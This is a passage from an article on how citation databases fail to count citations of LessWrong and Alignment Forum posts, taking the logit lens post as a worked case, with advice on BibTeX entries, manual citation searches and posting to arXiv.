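| Semantic Scholar | Publishers, indexes, preprint servers and web crawls | Supplied metadata or a readable PDF | Stays unlinked in the published method | Free search, API and monthly downloads |
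| OpenAlex | Scholarly indexes and repositories | — | — | Open, with bulk download |
| Scopus | Journals, books and conference papers that Elsevier selects | — | — | By subscription; no bulk download |

The dashes mark what Kinney and colleagues' comparison of providers doesn't cover. For a forum post, the main contrast is between the top two rows. Google Scholar is more likely to have a record of the post, but Semantic Scholar makes it much easier to check whether a particular reference has been counted.

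### Tools that inherit the gap

Many other tools, including Elicit, take data from Semantic Scholar. By early 2023 Ai2 had issued more than 700 keys for its API, to users ranging from students to companies, and the API handled almost 150 million requests in December 2022. A program that relies on this data can't find a post that has no record there, and its users may not know the post is missing.

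Ai2 has a research assistant, Asta, whose search interface can return a paper's citations, references and "tldr". Semantic Scholar also uses "tldr" for its machine-written summaries, so Asta probably draws on Semantic Scholar's records. If so, someone who asks Asta where an alignment idea came from could get the first arXiv paper to discuss the idea rather than the forum post that introduced it.

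Conference organisers can also use Semantic Scholar to match reviewers with submissions. They upload the submissions and the reviewers' Semantic Scholar IDs, and the software compares each submission with the three most similar papers by each reviewer. A researcher who has written dozens of posts about reward functions, but whose recorded papers are all about something else, would look like a poor match for a paper on reward functions. The software checks for conflicts of interest by looking for past co-authors, so it could also miss a conflict between two people who have only written forum posts together.

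A post that has a record may still be missing from bibliometric studies, which use publication data to measure research. A study based on S2ORC would leave out bare records because Lo and colleagues removed them. A study that selected papers by field could miss them too, since about 60 million of Semantic Scholar's 205 million records had no field in January 2023, mostly for lack of information. The software can assign a field from a title alone unless the title is too ambiguous. *What failure looks like*, for example, could easily be the title of a paper about engineering or medicine.

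Semantic Scholar says in its FAQ that its counts differ from other sites' partly because it focuses on published articles and preprints. It also advises against using its h-index, a measure of an author's output and citations, to compare or assess researchers, because citation rates vary between fields and the measure ignores career stage. Alignment researchers also differ in where they publish, which is another reason not to use it for them.

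## How papers cite forum posts, and which citations get counted

Even if a database has a record of a forum post, it counts a citation only when software can tell from the citing paper which post the author meant. Authors refer to posts in many ways, some of which give the software nothing to match. *interpreting GPT: the logit lens* is a useful example because papers from 2026 still cite it.

A writer using the name nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a LessWrong post in August 2020. The post studies GPT-2, a language model that passes text through a stack of layers and converts the last layer's output into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). Nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to the earlier layers to show how the prediction develops. After "model with 175", for example, an earlier layer's top prediction was "million" and the last layer's was a comma,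 while the correct answer was "billion". The method is now a standard tool, and *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) provides software that extends it to newer models.

### One post in ten papers

Nine papers from 2025 and 2026 list the post in their bibliographies. All give the username and the year 2020, but they differ on nearly everything else. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) capitalises the username as if it were a surname. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives the post's URL without naming the site, while *C-ΔΘ* (2026) names LessWrong but gives no URL.

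*From Stories to Features* (2026) and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) put "LessWrong" where the name of a journal or publisher would go. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) puts it in a closing note, and *Capsule Lens* (2026) uses the longer note "LessWrong blog post". Wang and *LoRA-Drop* (2026) omit the site's name but include the month and the day of access.

A tenth paper, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), credits the post in a footnote to its passage on the logit lens. The footnote links to "the following blog post" but gives no author, title or year.

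| Paper | Title as printed | Site named | Address | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Interpreting GPT: the logit lens | No | Yes | August 2020, with access date |
| *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* | Interpreting gpt: The logit lens | No | Yes | 2020 |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Interpreting gpt: The logit lens | At the end | Yes | 2020 |
| *LoRA-Drop* | Interpreting gpt: The logit lens | No | Yes | August 2020, with access date |
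| *C-ΔΘ* | Interpreting GPT: The logit lens | At the end | No | 2020 |
| *How Language Models Process Negation* | interpreting gpt: the logit lens | No | Yes | 2020 |
| *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* | Interpreting gpt: The logit lens | After the title | Yes | 2020 |
| *Capsule Lens* | Interpreting gpt: The logit lens | At the end | Yes | 2020 |
| *From Stories to Features* | Interpreting GPT: The logit lens | After the title | Yes | 2020 |
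| *Agentic Large Language Models* | None | No | In a footnote | None |

These papers illustrate the range of forms but don't show how common each one is.

Some of the entries were probably copied from other papers. Wang accessed the post on 22 February 2025. *LoRA-Drop*, which came out almost a year later and also cites Wang, gives the same access date, so it probably copied Wang's entry. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, describe copying references from other papers as one source of careless citation. Copying an entry doesn't prove that anyone skipped the post, but it spreads the form the first author chose, including any mistakes.

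The addresses contain mistakes too. Each LessWrong address includes a 17-character code that identifies the post. In the text extracted from *Agentic Large Language Models*, one letter of the code is in the wrong case, and in the text from *Capsule Lens*, several characters are wrong. The extraction software may have introduced these errors, since it can misread a string that isn't a word. A database that extracts text from the same PDFs could make similar mistakes.

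References to other kinds of publications contain errors too. Bornmann and Leibel report that most studies of citation errors find them in 10% to 20% of citations, but those figures also include citations that don't support the claim they are cited for.

### What matching does with each form

Most of the differences in the table shouldn't affect matching in Semantic Scholar. The rule Lo and colleagues published for S2ORC ignores capitalization and punctuation in titles, so all nine bibliography entries score a perfect 1 against the post's real title. The username is the same in all nine apart from one capital letter, so the live database's fuzzy author matching should also accept it.

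A missing or damaged address shouldn't matter either, because the rule uses only the title. The entry in *C-ΔΘ* is therefore as good as the others for this purpose, though a reader who wants the post has to search for it.

The position of the address may matter more. The post's title has 29 three-character fragments. If the software took the word "LessWrong" for the end of the title, the result would have 38 distinct fragments, including all 29 from the real title. The score would be

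$$S = \frac{2 \times 29}{29 + 38} \approx 0.87$$

which is above the 0.8 that the rule requires. The title could absorb up to 14 extra fragments before the link failed. The post's full address is about 80 characters long, so absorbing it would break the link. Five of the nine entries print the address directly after the title, where this mistake seems most likely.

Losing part of the title would do as much damage. If the software dropped everything before the colon, as an earlier version did with one biomedical title, only "the logit lens" would remain, which has 12 fragments and would score about 0.59.

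It is hard to say how often such errors affect forum posts. Lo and colleagues cite a test on 9,500 papers in which GROBID, the program they used to read bibliographies, scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed and wrong results. They found similar performance on 200 papers from their own collection. Neither test measured accuracy specifically for web addresses or forum posts.

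The software doesn't compare titles for the footnote in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Kinney and colleagues describe citation linking as a search for references in a paper's bibliography, so a link in a footnote gives the software nothing to match. The raised number that marks the footnote doesn't help either. GROBID sometimes wrongly treated such numbers as citations, so Lo and colleagues had to filter them out.

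For Google Scholar, the outcomes are mostly inferences from its general guidelines.

| How the paper credits the post | Semantic Scholar | Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliography entry with the full title | Linked if the post has a record (documented for S2ORC, inferred for the live database) | Probably linked to a page or a citation-only record (inferred) |
| Entry whose title the software misreads badly | Unlinked (calculated from the S2ORC rule) | Lost, or attached to a second record (inferred) |
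| Link in a footnote or in the text only | Not counted (documented) | Probably not counted (inferred) |
| Citation of a later paper instead | Counted for the later paper (documented) | Counted for the later paper (documented) |
| No citation | Not counted | Not counted |

The first row depends on whether the post has a record. Google Scholar could have created a citation-only record from any of the nine entries. Semantic Scholar could have acquired one from the Microsoft Academic Graph, which was still running when the post appeared. Neither record is confirmed, but a title search in each database would show whether it exists.

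Losing the link also loses information about how important the post was to the citing paper. Semantic Scholar marks some citations as "Highly Influential", partly based on wording such as "build upon" or "inspired by" in the citing sentence. Without a link, a forum post can't receive this label, even if the citing sentence uses such wording.

### Citing a later paper, or nothing

Authors can also use the logit lens without citing nostalgebraist. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) calls it "a widely used technique" and explains it with an equation. The passage doesn't credit anyone with inventing the method, and it cites only two later papers by Mor Geva and colleagues, to support the claim that the method's results are often interpretable.

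Another candidate for citation is *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023), which added a small trained correction at each layer to make the intermediate predictions more reliable. It is on arXiv and has a ready-made reference, so it is easier to cite than nostalgebraist's original post. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) cites both, crediting nostalgebraist with the original method and Belrose and colleagues with the improvement.

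Citing only the later paper can be correct. Bornmann and Leibel argue that a citation is most useful for measuring influence when it identifies the work the author actually drew on, even if that work isn't the first or most important on the subject. By that standard, citing only the tuned lens paper is right for someone who used the tuned lens and learned about it from Belrose and colleagues, but wrong for someone who ran nostalgebraist's original method. In both cases the post goes uncited, so its citation count can understate how many people use its idea.

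Some authors cite nothing because they consider the method common knowledge. Sociologists of science use the term *obliteration by incorporation* for when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source. This happens to journal articles too, but a pseudonymous post may be more vulnerable because it has less of a name to attach to the idea. For instance, a chapter on the Bau Lab's teaching site traces the technique to "an anonymous blog post". The chapter gives the post's title, but a student who looks up the post still won't find a conventional author to cite.

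### Why authors write the reference differently

One cause is BibTeX, the program many AI researchers use to format their bibliographies. An author enters each work with a type, such as `@article` or `@inproceedings`, and a set of fields, and BibTeX prints the entry in the style the conference or journal requires. BibTeX has no standard type for blog or forum posts, so authors have to choose between `@misc`, the type for works that fit nowhere else, and a type meant for another kind of work.

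The nine entries print their details in different orders, which suggests that their authors chose different entry types and fields. An `@article` entry with LessWrong as the journal would print the site's name and the year together, as *From Stories to Features* does. A `@misc` entry with the URL in the `howpublished` field and the site's name in the `note` field would produce the order in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

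BibTeX probably also explains why six of the nine print "gpt" in lower case. Many of its styles lowercase the capitals in a title unless the author puts braces around them, as in `{GPT}`. *Adding a citation system* (2026), a post on the blog Data Science Confidential, reports a failed attempt to add these braces automatically in the blog's BibTeX export and asks readers for help.

Citations of other websites vary in the same way. Red Blob Games (2026), a site of programming tutorials, found that every paper citing its pages used a different format. Its author looked for a better model at Distill, an online machine learning journal, which prints a text citation and a BibTeX entry at the bottom of each article for readers to copy. LessWrong readers have had to write their own citations or copy somebody else's.

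Style guides give conflicting advice about what to include when citing a blog post. *How to formally cite a blog post* (2011) compared two of the main ones. The American Psychological Association's format gave the author, date, title and address, with the label "Web log post", but left out the name of the blog. The *Chicago Manual of Style* included it. Both manuals have since come out in new editions, but the disagreement shows how two careful authors could follow the rules and cite the same post differently.

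A forum post can appear on more than one site. All the addresses in the ten papers are on LessWrong, but The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns posts into speech, introduces the post as published by nostalgebraist on the AI Alignment Forum. The post can also be read on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong. The title is the same in all these places, so title matching should still work, but anyone searching for references by address has to try several addresses.

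Pseudonyms also cause variation, though less here than one might expect. None of the nine papers replaces "nostalgebraist" with a real name, so the entries agree on the author's name.

### Doubts about citing unreviewed posts

Authors may also leave a post out on purpose. Readers tend to take a reference as support for a claim, but a forum post can appear without review. If the poster uses a pseudonym, readers can't easily look up their training or conflicts of interest. The poster can also change the text later, without the numbered versions that arXiv keeps. A researcher might reasonably worry that a reviewer or examiner will think less of a paper that relies on such a source.

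The logit lens shows that these worries have some basis. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, the original method suffers from "basis drift", meaning that layers represent information in somewhat different ways, so a conversion designed for the last layer can misread earlier ones. In one example from Belrose and colleagues, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model from another developer. The post alone is therefore weak evidence that the method works in general.

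The post is more careful than its format might suggest. Nostalgebraist presented it as an observation about GPT-2 and warned that the lens shows only part of what happens inside the model. Readers then checked parts of the post, and one pointed out that a chart could mislead because KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is not a true distance. Nostalgebraist added a section explaining the problem, with new charts. In May 2021 another update linked to tests on more models and to a variant of the method that worked much better on some of them. No editor required any of this, so another post might not have had the same scrutiny.

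A student writing a dissertation on AI alignment and law asked on LessWrong how to justify citing the site. One commenter replied that each post should be judged by whether it suits the particular use, because the site as a whole has no single standing. Some posts resemble papers that haven't been peer reviewed, while others are closer to white papers, news reports, textbook chapters or primary sources. Another commenter said they had cited LessWrong as a blog, which is an option in the reference manager Zotero.

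This is the better approach, and researchers already treat other unreviewed work this way. The bibliographies that include nostalgebraist's post also list many arXiv preprints, so lack of peer review can't be the whole objection. Whether an informal note is a proper source depends mostly on what it is cited for. Researchers should cite the post when they explain where the logit lens came from, because it is the primary source for that, whatever its quality. To support a claim that the method is reliable, they should cite later work that tested it.

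### Requests for a citation tool

One user requested a citation button for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, noting that MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, already offers ready-made citations. A commenter thought that generating BibTeX would be easy but only mildly useful, and that getting posts into Google Scholar and other services that count citations would be harder but more valuable. Another user suggested using metadata tags to do this.

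A BibTeX button could still improve citation counts indirectly, because consistent references are easier to match and less likely to produce duplicate citation-only records. It would also remove one reason to leave a post out of the bibliography or mention it only in a footnote.

A user raised the subject again in 2026, arguing that the lack of a citation tool partly explains why policy reports largely ignore research on the two sites. The user offered no measurements. They conceded that most AI posts aren't fit for such reports, but said that some are and aren't available anywhere easier to cite.

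A site developer replied that it would be reasonable to add the tool, along with a PDF export, to the menu on each post. If a volunteer submitted the code, the developer wrote, "I would review and accept it." The developer was unsure whether posts would need DOIs, but another user thought a title, link and list of authors would be enough.

The same user found it awkward that the list would sometimes contain usernames but saw no easy solution. Someone else suggested telling authors that people are more likely to cite them if they use their real names as usernames.

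As of October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether anyone has since added the tool. Nobody in the exchange reported having written the code. Papers from August, September and October 2026 still cite the logit lens post in different forms. This would be expected without a tool, but it could also happen with one, because authors often reuse old entries. Opening the menu on any LessWrong post should show whether the tool exists.

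A tool would need to handle names carefully. Language Data and Reasoning Lab's *a post that can be cited* (2024) demonstrates a Stanford blog that generates its own BibTeX entries. The software treats the lab's name as a person's and gives the author as "Data and Reasoning Lab, Language". BibTeX uses the word "and" to separate authors, so it would read this as two people. Usernames and group accounts on LessWrong could cause similar errors. Data Science Confidential's system shows a citation only on posts that the author has marked as citable, which might suit a forum.

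### A model reference

Until a tool exists, an author can write the entry by hand. For the logit lens post it could look like this, with the post's full address copied from the browser in place of the capitals:

```bibtex
@misc{nostalgebraist2020logitlens,
  author       = {nostalgebraist},
  title        = {interpreting {GPT}: the logit lens},
  howpublished = {LessWrong},
  month        = aug,
  year         = {2020},
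  url          = {FULL ADDRESS OF THE POST},
  note         = {Forum post. Accessed 7 October 2026}
}
```

The BibTeX entry for a forum post uses the type `@misc` because calling the post a journal article could mislead readers about peer review. The entry must also appear in the paper's bibliography, so the text has to cite it with a normal citation command. A footnote can add a link but shouldn't replace the entry.

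The `author` field has the name shown on the post, since a record of the page would most likely have that name too. If the author also publishes under a real name and has publicly linked the two names, the note can include the real name. A group's name needs a second pair of braces so BibTeX doesn't split it into several people.

The `title` field matters most for matching and should contain the whole title, including the part after the colon. The braces around "GPT" keep its capitals in print, though the databases probably ignore them.

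The site's name goes in `howpublished`, which tells readers what kind of source it is and, in most styles, separates the title from the URL. LessWrong is the safer site to name because everything on the Alignment Forum also appears there. An author who read the post on the Alignment Forum can say so in the note.

The `year` and `month` give the date the post was published, not the date it was accessed. They help distinguish the post from later work with a similar title and establish when the idea appeared, which matters for any discussion in the paper of who had it first.

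The `url` field is mainly for human readers, who would otherwise have to search for the post. Copying the address is safer than typing it because the code in the middle is easy to mistype. Some older BibTeX styles ignore this field, in which case the address can go at the end of the note.

Readers can use the access date to tell which version of the text the citing author saw. Nostalgebraist updated the post in May 2021, about nine months after publishing it, so papers written before and after the update could cite the same title and address but refer to different texts. If a claim depends on exact wording, the citing author can also save a copy in a web archive and put its address in the note.

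## Finding the citations that the databases miss

When a database fails to link a reference to a forum post, a text search can still find the reference in the citing paper. One person can do this by hand for a single post or author. The search gives a second count to report beside the database's own, along with a list of the citing papers.

### What to search for

Google Scholar is a good place to start because it searches the text of papers, including their bibliographies. Its results can include papers that are missing from the post's "Cited by" count. An ordinary web search may also find reports and theses that Google Scholar doesn't include. Putting quotation marks around each term keeps the results close to exact matches.

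| Search term | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact title | References with or without an address | Shortened or misspelt titles, and bare links |
| The identifier in the post's address | Links anywhere in the text, whichever forum they point to | References with no address or a damaged one |
| Username, and real name if public | References that change the title | References that name no author, or the wrong one |
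| Title or identifier in Scopus's reference field | References in journals the searcher can't open | Papers outside Scopus, including many preprints |

No single search finds every citation. For example, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites a post called *Outer vs. inner misalignment: Three framings* and gives "Alignment Forum" as its author. A search for the real author would miss that reference, but a search for the title or the identifier would find it. *C-ΔΘ* cites the logit lens post without a URL, so only a search for the title or the username would find that reference.

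Searching for an author's username is the quickest way to find citations to all their work, if the username is rare. Gwern Branwen says in a comment on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* that he checks every Google Scholar hit for "gwern" by hand to find people who have used his data. A common name returns too many results unless the searcher adds part of a title.

In *A systematic method for identifying references to academic research in grey literature*, Bickley, Kousha and Thelwall (2021) measured how well such combinations work. They were looking for academic research cited in UK government documents, the reverse of the case here, but the matching problem is much the same. They tried 21 rules on 50 documents containing 1,692 usable references. The best rule looked for the lead author's surname and the title within 200 characters of each other, in either order, and produced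 1,671 matches. A 50-character limit produced only 1,173.

Searching by surname and year worked far worse, returning more than 177,000 matches, nearly all of them false. For example, a search for "Ng 2018" can match the end of "predicting 2018". Author and title are therefore a reliable query, but author and year work only when the name is as unusual as "nostalgebraist".

Bickley and colleagues also left out titles of fewer than five words because they are too generic, and cut long titles to their first ten words because line breaks can interrupt them. Many forum titles are short. For example, *What failure looks like* has four words and *Embedded Agents* has two, so both need the author's name in the query. For a long title, the first several words are usually enough.

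Semantic Scholar's API is better for checking the references of a known paper than for discovering new citing papers.

### One post at several addresses

A post has a different address on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, but all three addresses contain the same 17-character identifier. For example, *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a post by Riedel and Deibel that introduces a catalogue of research on the safety of very powerful AI, has the identifier `4DegbDJJiMX2b3EKm` on all three sites. A search for the LessWrong address would miss a paper that links to the Alignment Forum's copy, but a search for the identifier can find papers that link to either copy.

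The identifier also helps when another part of the address is damaged. In the text of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a stray space separates the identifier of one LessWrong post from the rest of its address. The space may come from the paper or from the software that extracted the text. Searching for the identifier could find this citation even if searching for the full address doesn't.

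The search finds nothing if a character in the identifier is wrong, as in the extracted text of *Capsule Lens*. Google also doesn't explain how Scholar handles long strings that aren't words, so it is sensible to test the search first on a paper that definitely prints the address. If that paper doesn't come up, the absence of other results means little.

The EA Forum needs a separate search because it has its own database. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, for example, has a different identifier there, although the text is the same.

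### Reading the hits

The searches will return many of the same papers, so the first step is to merge the lists. Someone then has to open each paper and find the passage that cites the post. A title search can return a paper that happens to use the same phrase, and a username search can return one that cites a different post. An identifier search can return a paper that cites only a comment under the post, because a link to a comment usually contains the post's identifier. Those papers belong in a separate column.

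For each confirmed paper, the searcher should record whether the post appears in the bibliography, in a footnote or only in the text. When comparing the results with a database's count, the searcher should include only the bibliography entries, because neither database is likely to count footnotes or mentions in the text.

Removing duplicates takes some judgement. A preprint and the conference paper that grew out of it should count once, even if the title changed, and so should a paper hosted on two websites. A thesis that reprints a published chapter is a less clear case, and any consistent rule will do if the report states it. Citations from other forum posts are best counted separately, because a reader will probably take the total to mean academic papers.

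### A worked example

Suppose a user called saltmarsh wrote a post called *Why gridworld agents hoard keys* (the user, the post and the numbers here are all invented). Searching for the title returns 19 hits, for the identifier 11 and for the username 14. Scopus returns another 5, for a total of 49.

| Step | Change | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hits from all four searches | | 49 |
| Merge papers that more than one search found | −22 | 27 |
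| Remove papers that don't cite the post | −6 | 21 |
| Merge preprints with their published versions | −3 | 18 |
| Add a paper found only in Google Scholar's "Cited by" list | +1 | 19 |

Of the six papers that don't cite the post, two use the words in its title to mean something else, three cite other posts by saltmarsh, and one is actually a copy of the post.

Google Scholar has a citation-only record for the post, and its "Cited by" list contains nine papers. The searches had already found eight of them, so the list adds one to the total. The overlap is also a rough test of the searches. If they had found only three of the nine, the searcher would have reason to try other spellings.

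Of the final 19 papers, 15 list the post in their bibliographies and 4 only link to it in a footnote or the text. Google Scholar counts 9 of the 15 bibliography references as citations, a capture rate of 60%. The true rate may be lower because the searches may have missed other references. Semantic Scholar has no record of the post, and the report should show this as a missing record instead of a zero.

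A fair summary would be "15 references and 4 other links found on 7 October 2026; Google Scholar counts 9; Semantic Scholar has no record." It should include the list of papers so that others can check the work or add to it.

### How the LSE counted citations of its blogs

The London School of Economics (LSE) ran a similar search for citations of its own blogs in 2017. This evidence is older and mostly from another field, since more than 80% of the citing works were in the social sciences. The LSE's blogs also have editors who select and revise each post, which may make academics more willing to cite them.

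*How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (Arrebola, 2017) reported that more than 800 journal articles and books in Scopus had cited LSE blog posts. The Impact Blog had the most citations, with more than 200. The article links to a simple Scopus query for works whose references contain the web domain that the LSE's blogs share.

The LSE team then used Webometric Analyst, a program from the University of Wolverhampton, to extract the addresses of the cited posts. Sorting the addresses alphabetically grouped repeated citations of the same post. One post about how academics use Twitter had six citations by different authors.

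The team took its approach from *News stories as evidence for research?*, in which Kousha and Thelwall counted citations of BBC News. Their first search covered four common forms of BBC web address and matched 31,631 publications from 2000 to 2015. A broader search that also accepted references naming BBC News without an address matched more than 37,000, about 17% more. The two searches differed in other ways too, so missing addresses don't account for the whole increase. Arrebola describes only the search by address, so the LSE's totals are probably too low.

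Kousha and Thelwall also had to handle stories that appeared at several addresses. They counted a reference if it contained either the story's title or the unique last part of its address, which is what a forum searcher would use. With this rule, they found 40 citations of a story headlined "Iraq war illegal, says Annan". They corrected obvious typing errors in addresses and excluded 164 stories whose titles had fewer than three words.

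Someone with a Scopus subscription could repeat the LSE's search for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in an afternoon. But the search would cover a smaller share of the relevant literature, because Scopus leaves out many preprints.

Arrebola found in interviews that some academics had cited an LSE post even though a journal article on the same research existed, sometimes because the post went into more detail. A search for the article alone would miss these citations. Anyone counting the citations of a whole research project can include them by searching for both works and counting a paper that cites both only once.

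### What the searches still miss

If the searcher reads the hits carefully, most of the remaining errors make the count too low, so the safest choice is to report it as a minimum.

Google Scholar may show a line of text that matches the search, but a paywall can stop the searcher from opening the paper to see what it cites. Papers that can't be checked belong in a separate "unconfirmed" row. Scopus can help because it displays reference lists, although it doesn't show links in footnotes.

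Some references are listed outside a paper's main bibliography, where few people look. *What Evidence We Would Miss If We Do Not Use Grey Literature?* (Kamei, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) examined nine software engineering reviews that drew on grey literature, which is material published outside normal academic channels, such as reports and blog posts. The reviews usually listed these sources in appendices, tables or separate files. A search of the main bibliography would miss them, and a full-text search would still miss any listed in a spreadsheet on another website.

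Missing and broken web addresses are another limit. In *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021) checked 1,246 references to grey literature in 126 reviews published from 2011 to 2018.

| State of the reference | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No URL given | 309 | 24.8% |
| URL given, but with access problems | 295 | 23.7% |
| Still available | 642 | 51.5% |

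According to the review's abstract, 49% of the URLs no longer work, but that figure includes references that never had a URL. About 31% of the 937 references with a URL had access problems.

These rates may not hold for alignment papers. Books and book chapters were the most common kind of grey literature in the sample, and authors often cite books without a URL. Many of the broken links led to company and consultant websites, which may be less stable than LessWrong.

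An identifier search misses a reference that has no address, though a title search can still find it. An identifier search still finds a dead link, because the link contains the identifier. If the paper citing that link gives no title, the searcher may be able to recover the post by trying the same identifier on one of the other two sites.

### Counting for the whole field

A search in October 2026 found no published count of academic citations of LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts. The closest projects leave out most of what such a count would need.

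Riedel and Deibel catalogued about 360 traditionally formatted works that safety organisations produced between 2016 and 2020, and about 570 other items, including some blog posts. They collected citation counts from Google Scholar with a Zotero add-on and corrected a few by hand where it had confused one paper with another, but they excluded blog posts from their analysis. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of peer-reviewed research, excludes both forums and acknowledges that a comprehensive analysis would include them.

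A larger collection comes from *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. The author started with about 350 papers and added roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then read the roughly 3,000 it had confidently classified as AI safety. The author warns that blog posts are underrepresented, but the collection could still be useful as a list of *citing* papers, since a program could search their full texts for links to the forums.

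A broader study could search all of arXiv. Clement, Bierbaum and colleagues (2019) published software that simplifies access to arXiv's public data, and used it to build a collection of full texts containing 11 billion words. Every standard link to a forum post has the same pattern, so a program could extract all the post identifiers in one pass and count how many papers contain each. It would need a second pass to search for titles, since some references don't include a link, and somebody would have to read a sample of the matches to estimate the error rate.

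Automated collection loses papers as well. Google Scholar reported 6,591 results for the government documents that Bickley and colleagues wanted, but they got readable text for only 3,374. Much of the loss came from retrieving the search results and downloading the files. A study of arXiv could avoid some of this loss by working from arXiv's own files, but it would miss papers published only elsewhere.

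## Moving a forum post to arXiv

An author can spare readers most of this searching by putting a version of the post on arXiv, which both Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar cover. The author has to decide whether the post is research, rewrite it as a paper, choose a subject class, find an endorser and get the paper past arXiv's moderators. Much of the advice on LessWrong dates from 2022, and arXiv has tightened its rules four times since October 2025, so some of that advice is now too optimistic.

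### Is the post a research paper?

arXiv wants original or substantive research that makes sense on its own and that professional researchers would want to keep. Most forum posts don't aim for this. Even Jan Brauner, an AI researcher who urged LessWrong authors to use arXiv, thought that most posts on the site shouldn't go there.

According to *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv usually rejects opinion pieces, proposals for future research, course projects and very short work. It normally accepts research articles, theses and books if they contain research and not just teaching material.

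Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section, where most alignment papers belong, has also restricted review articles, which survey existing literature, and position papers, which argue for a view. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that a journal or conference must peer-review and accept such a paper before its author submits it to arXiv. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject a paper without it. The restriction does not apply to ordinary research papers, including studies of how technology affects society.

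arXiv doesn't discuss forum posts in these policies, so the table applies its general categories to them.

| Kind of post | Likely treatment in arXiv's computer science section |
|---|---|
| Experiment or proof with a new result | Eligible as a research article |
| Literature review | Needs acceptance by a journal or conference first |
| Argument about AI risk or strategy | Needs prior acceptance as a position paper, or refused as opinion |
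| Research agenda | Usually refused as a proposal for future research |
| Short puzzle or observation | Usually refused as very short work |
| Series by one author | Eligible as a book if it presents research, but not usually as a textbook |
| Reply to another forum post | Eligible only if it stands alone as a paper |

arXiv does take short comments on other people's work, but with rare exceptions that work must already be on arXiv. A reply to a LessWrong post doesn't qualify.

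The 2025 practice most restricts the kind of writing the forums specialise in. Christiano's *What failure looks like* argues for a view of how AI could go wrong and reports no experiments, so it would probably count as a position paper today. A journal or conference would have to accept it before it could go on arXiv. By then the publisher would normally have given the databases a record of it, so an arXiv version would mainly add a free copy.

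Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, offered a rougher test in the LessWrong discussion of Brauner's proposal. He wrote that a post probably shouldn't go on arXiv if it took less than about 300 hours of work. He also said that arXiv's moderators had warned some professors that they would likely reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. arXiv has no rule about hours, and some forum authors got papers accepted after far fewer. But Hendrycks was worried about annoying the moderators, who have much more reason to be annoyed now.

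### Rewriting the post

arXiv's moderators expect a complete draft with properly prepared sections, figures, tables and references, in a neutral tone. A typical forum post needs an abstract, an explanation of whatever its first readers already knew, and a section on related work. The jokes usually have to go.

The arXiv version also needs a bibliography in place of the post's links. Compiling one takes time, but the posts and papers the author relied on may gain citations they didn't get from the original post.

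arXiv prefers LaTeX source files and requires them if the author used LaTeX, though it also takes PDFs from other programs. A LessWrong developer once built most of a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs, then shelved it near the end. Another user wrote a short script for the same job. Neither would do the rewriting, and Hendrycks thought automatic export unlikely to work because moderators look for the standard format of a machine learning conference.

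An author might now use a language model to convert the post. arXiv allows this if the paper reports any significant use of such tools, but each author remains responsible for everything in the paper. CERN Courier (2026), a physics magazine, reports that since May 2026 authors who submit unchecked model output have risked a year's suspension. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations of papers that don't exist. A model might invent a title or a co-author when turning dozens of informal links into a formal bibliography, so someone should open every reference before submitting.

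The arXiv version of a forum post should cite the original and give its date. According to *Availability of submissions*, arXiv assigns an identifier in the month when it announces a paper and can't back-date it. A 2022 post that reaches arXiv in 2026 will look four years newer than it is, which could matter if someone else published a similar idea in between. The paper should also keep the post's exact title, to help with reference matching.

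### Subject class and endorsement

Each arXiv paper has a primary subject class, and its author can request cross-listings in others. Hendrycks recommended Computers and Society (cs.CY) for conceptual or philosophical work. For technical work on neural networks, he suggested Machine Learning (cs.LG), or the classes for computer vision or language processing where they fit, and advised against using only Artificial Intelligence (cs.AI).

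DavidHolmes, a user who had 28 papers on arXiv outside computer science, gave a reason to keep the list of arXiv classes short. Moderators for every class on the list check the paper, and classes that attract more junk get stricter moderation. He didn't know whether cs.AI was one of the stricter classes, but its recent growth suggests that it could be. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, reports that submissions to cs.AI have increased more than sixfold in two years. Moderators can also move a paper to another class, so filing a position paper outside computer science is an unreliable way to avoid the 2025 practice.

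arXiv also requires an endorsement before someone submits a first paper in a field. An academic email address used to be enough. Since 21 January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author, as Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, explains. People who have already posted in the same field are exempt. This mostly affects students and academics new to arXiv, since independent researchers on the forums often had no academic address to rely on anyway.

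Some newcomers may still be endorsed automatically. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv may do this in mathematics if the account owner has an institutional email address and has claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. A copy of arXiv's general help page also describes automatic endorsement for most authors at known institutions, but this looks like the older rule. In computer science, it is safer for a newcomer to assume they will need a person to endorse them.

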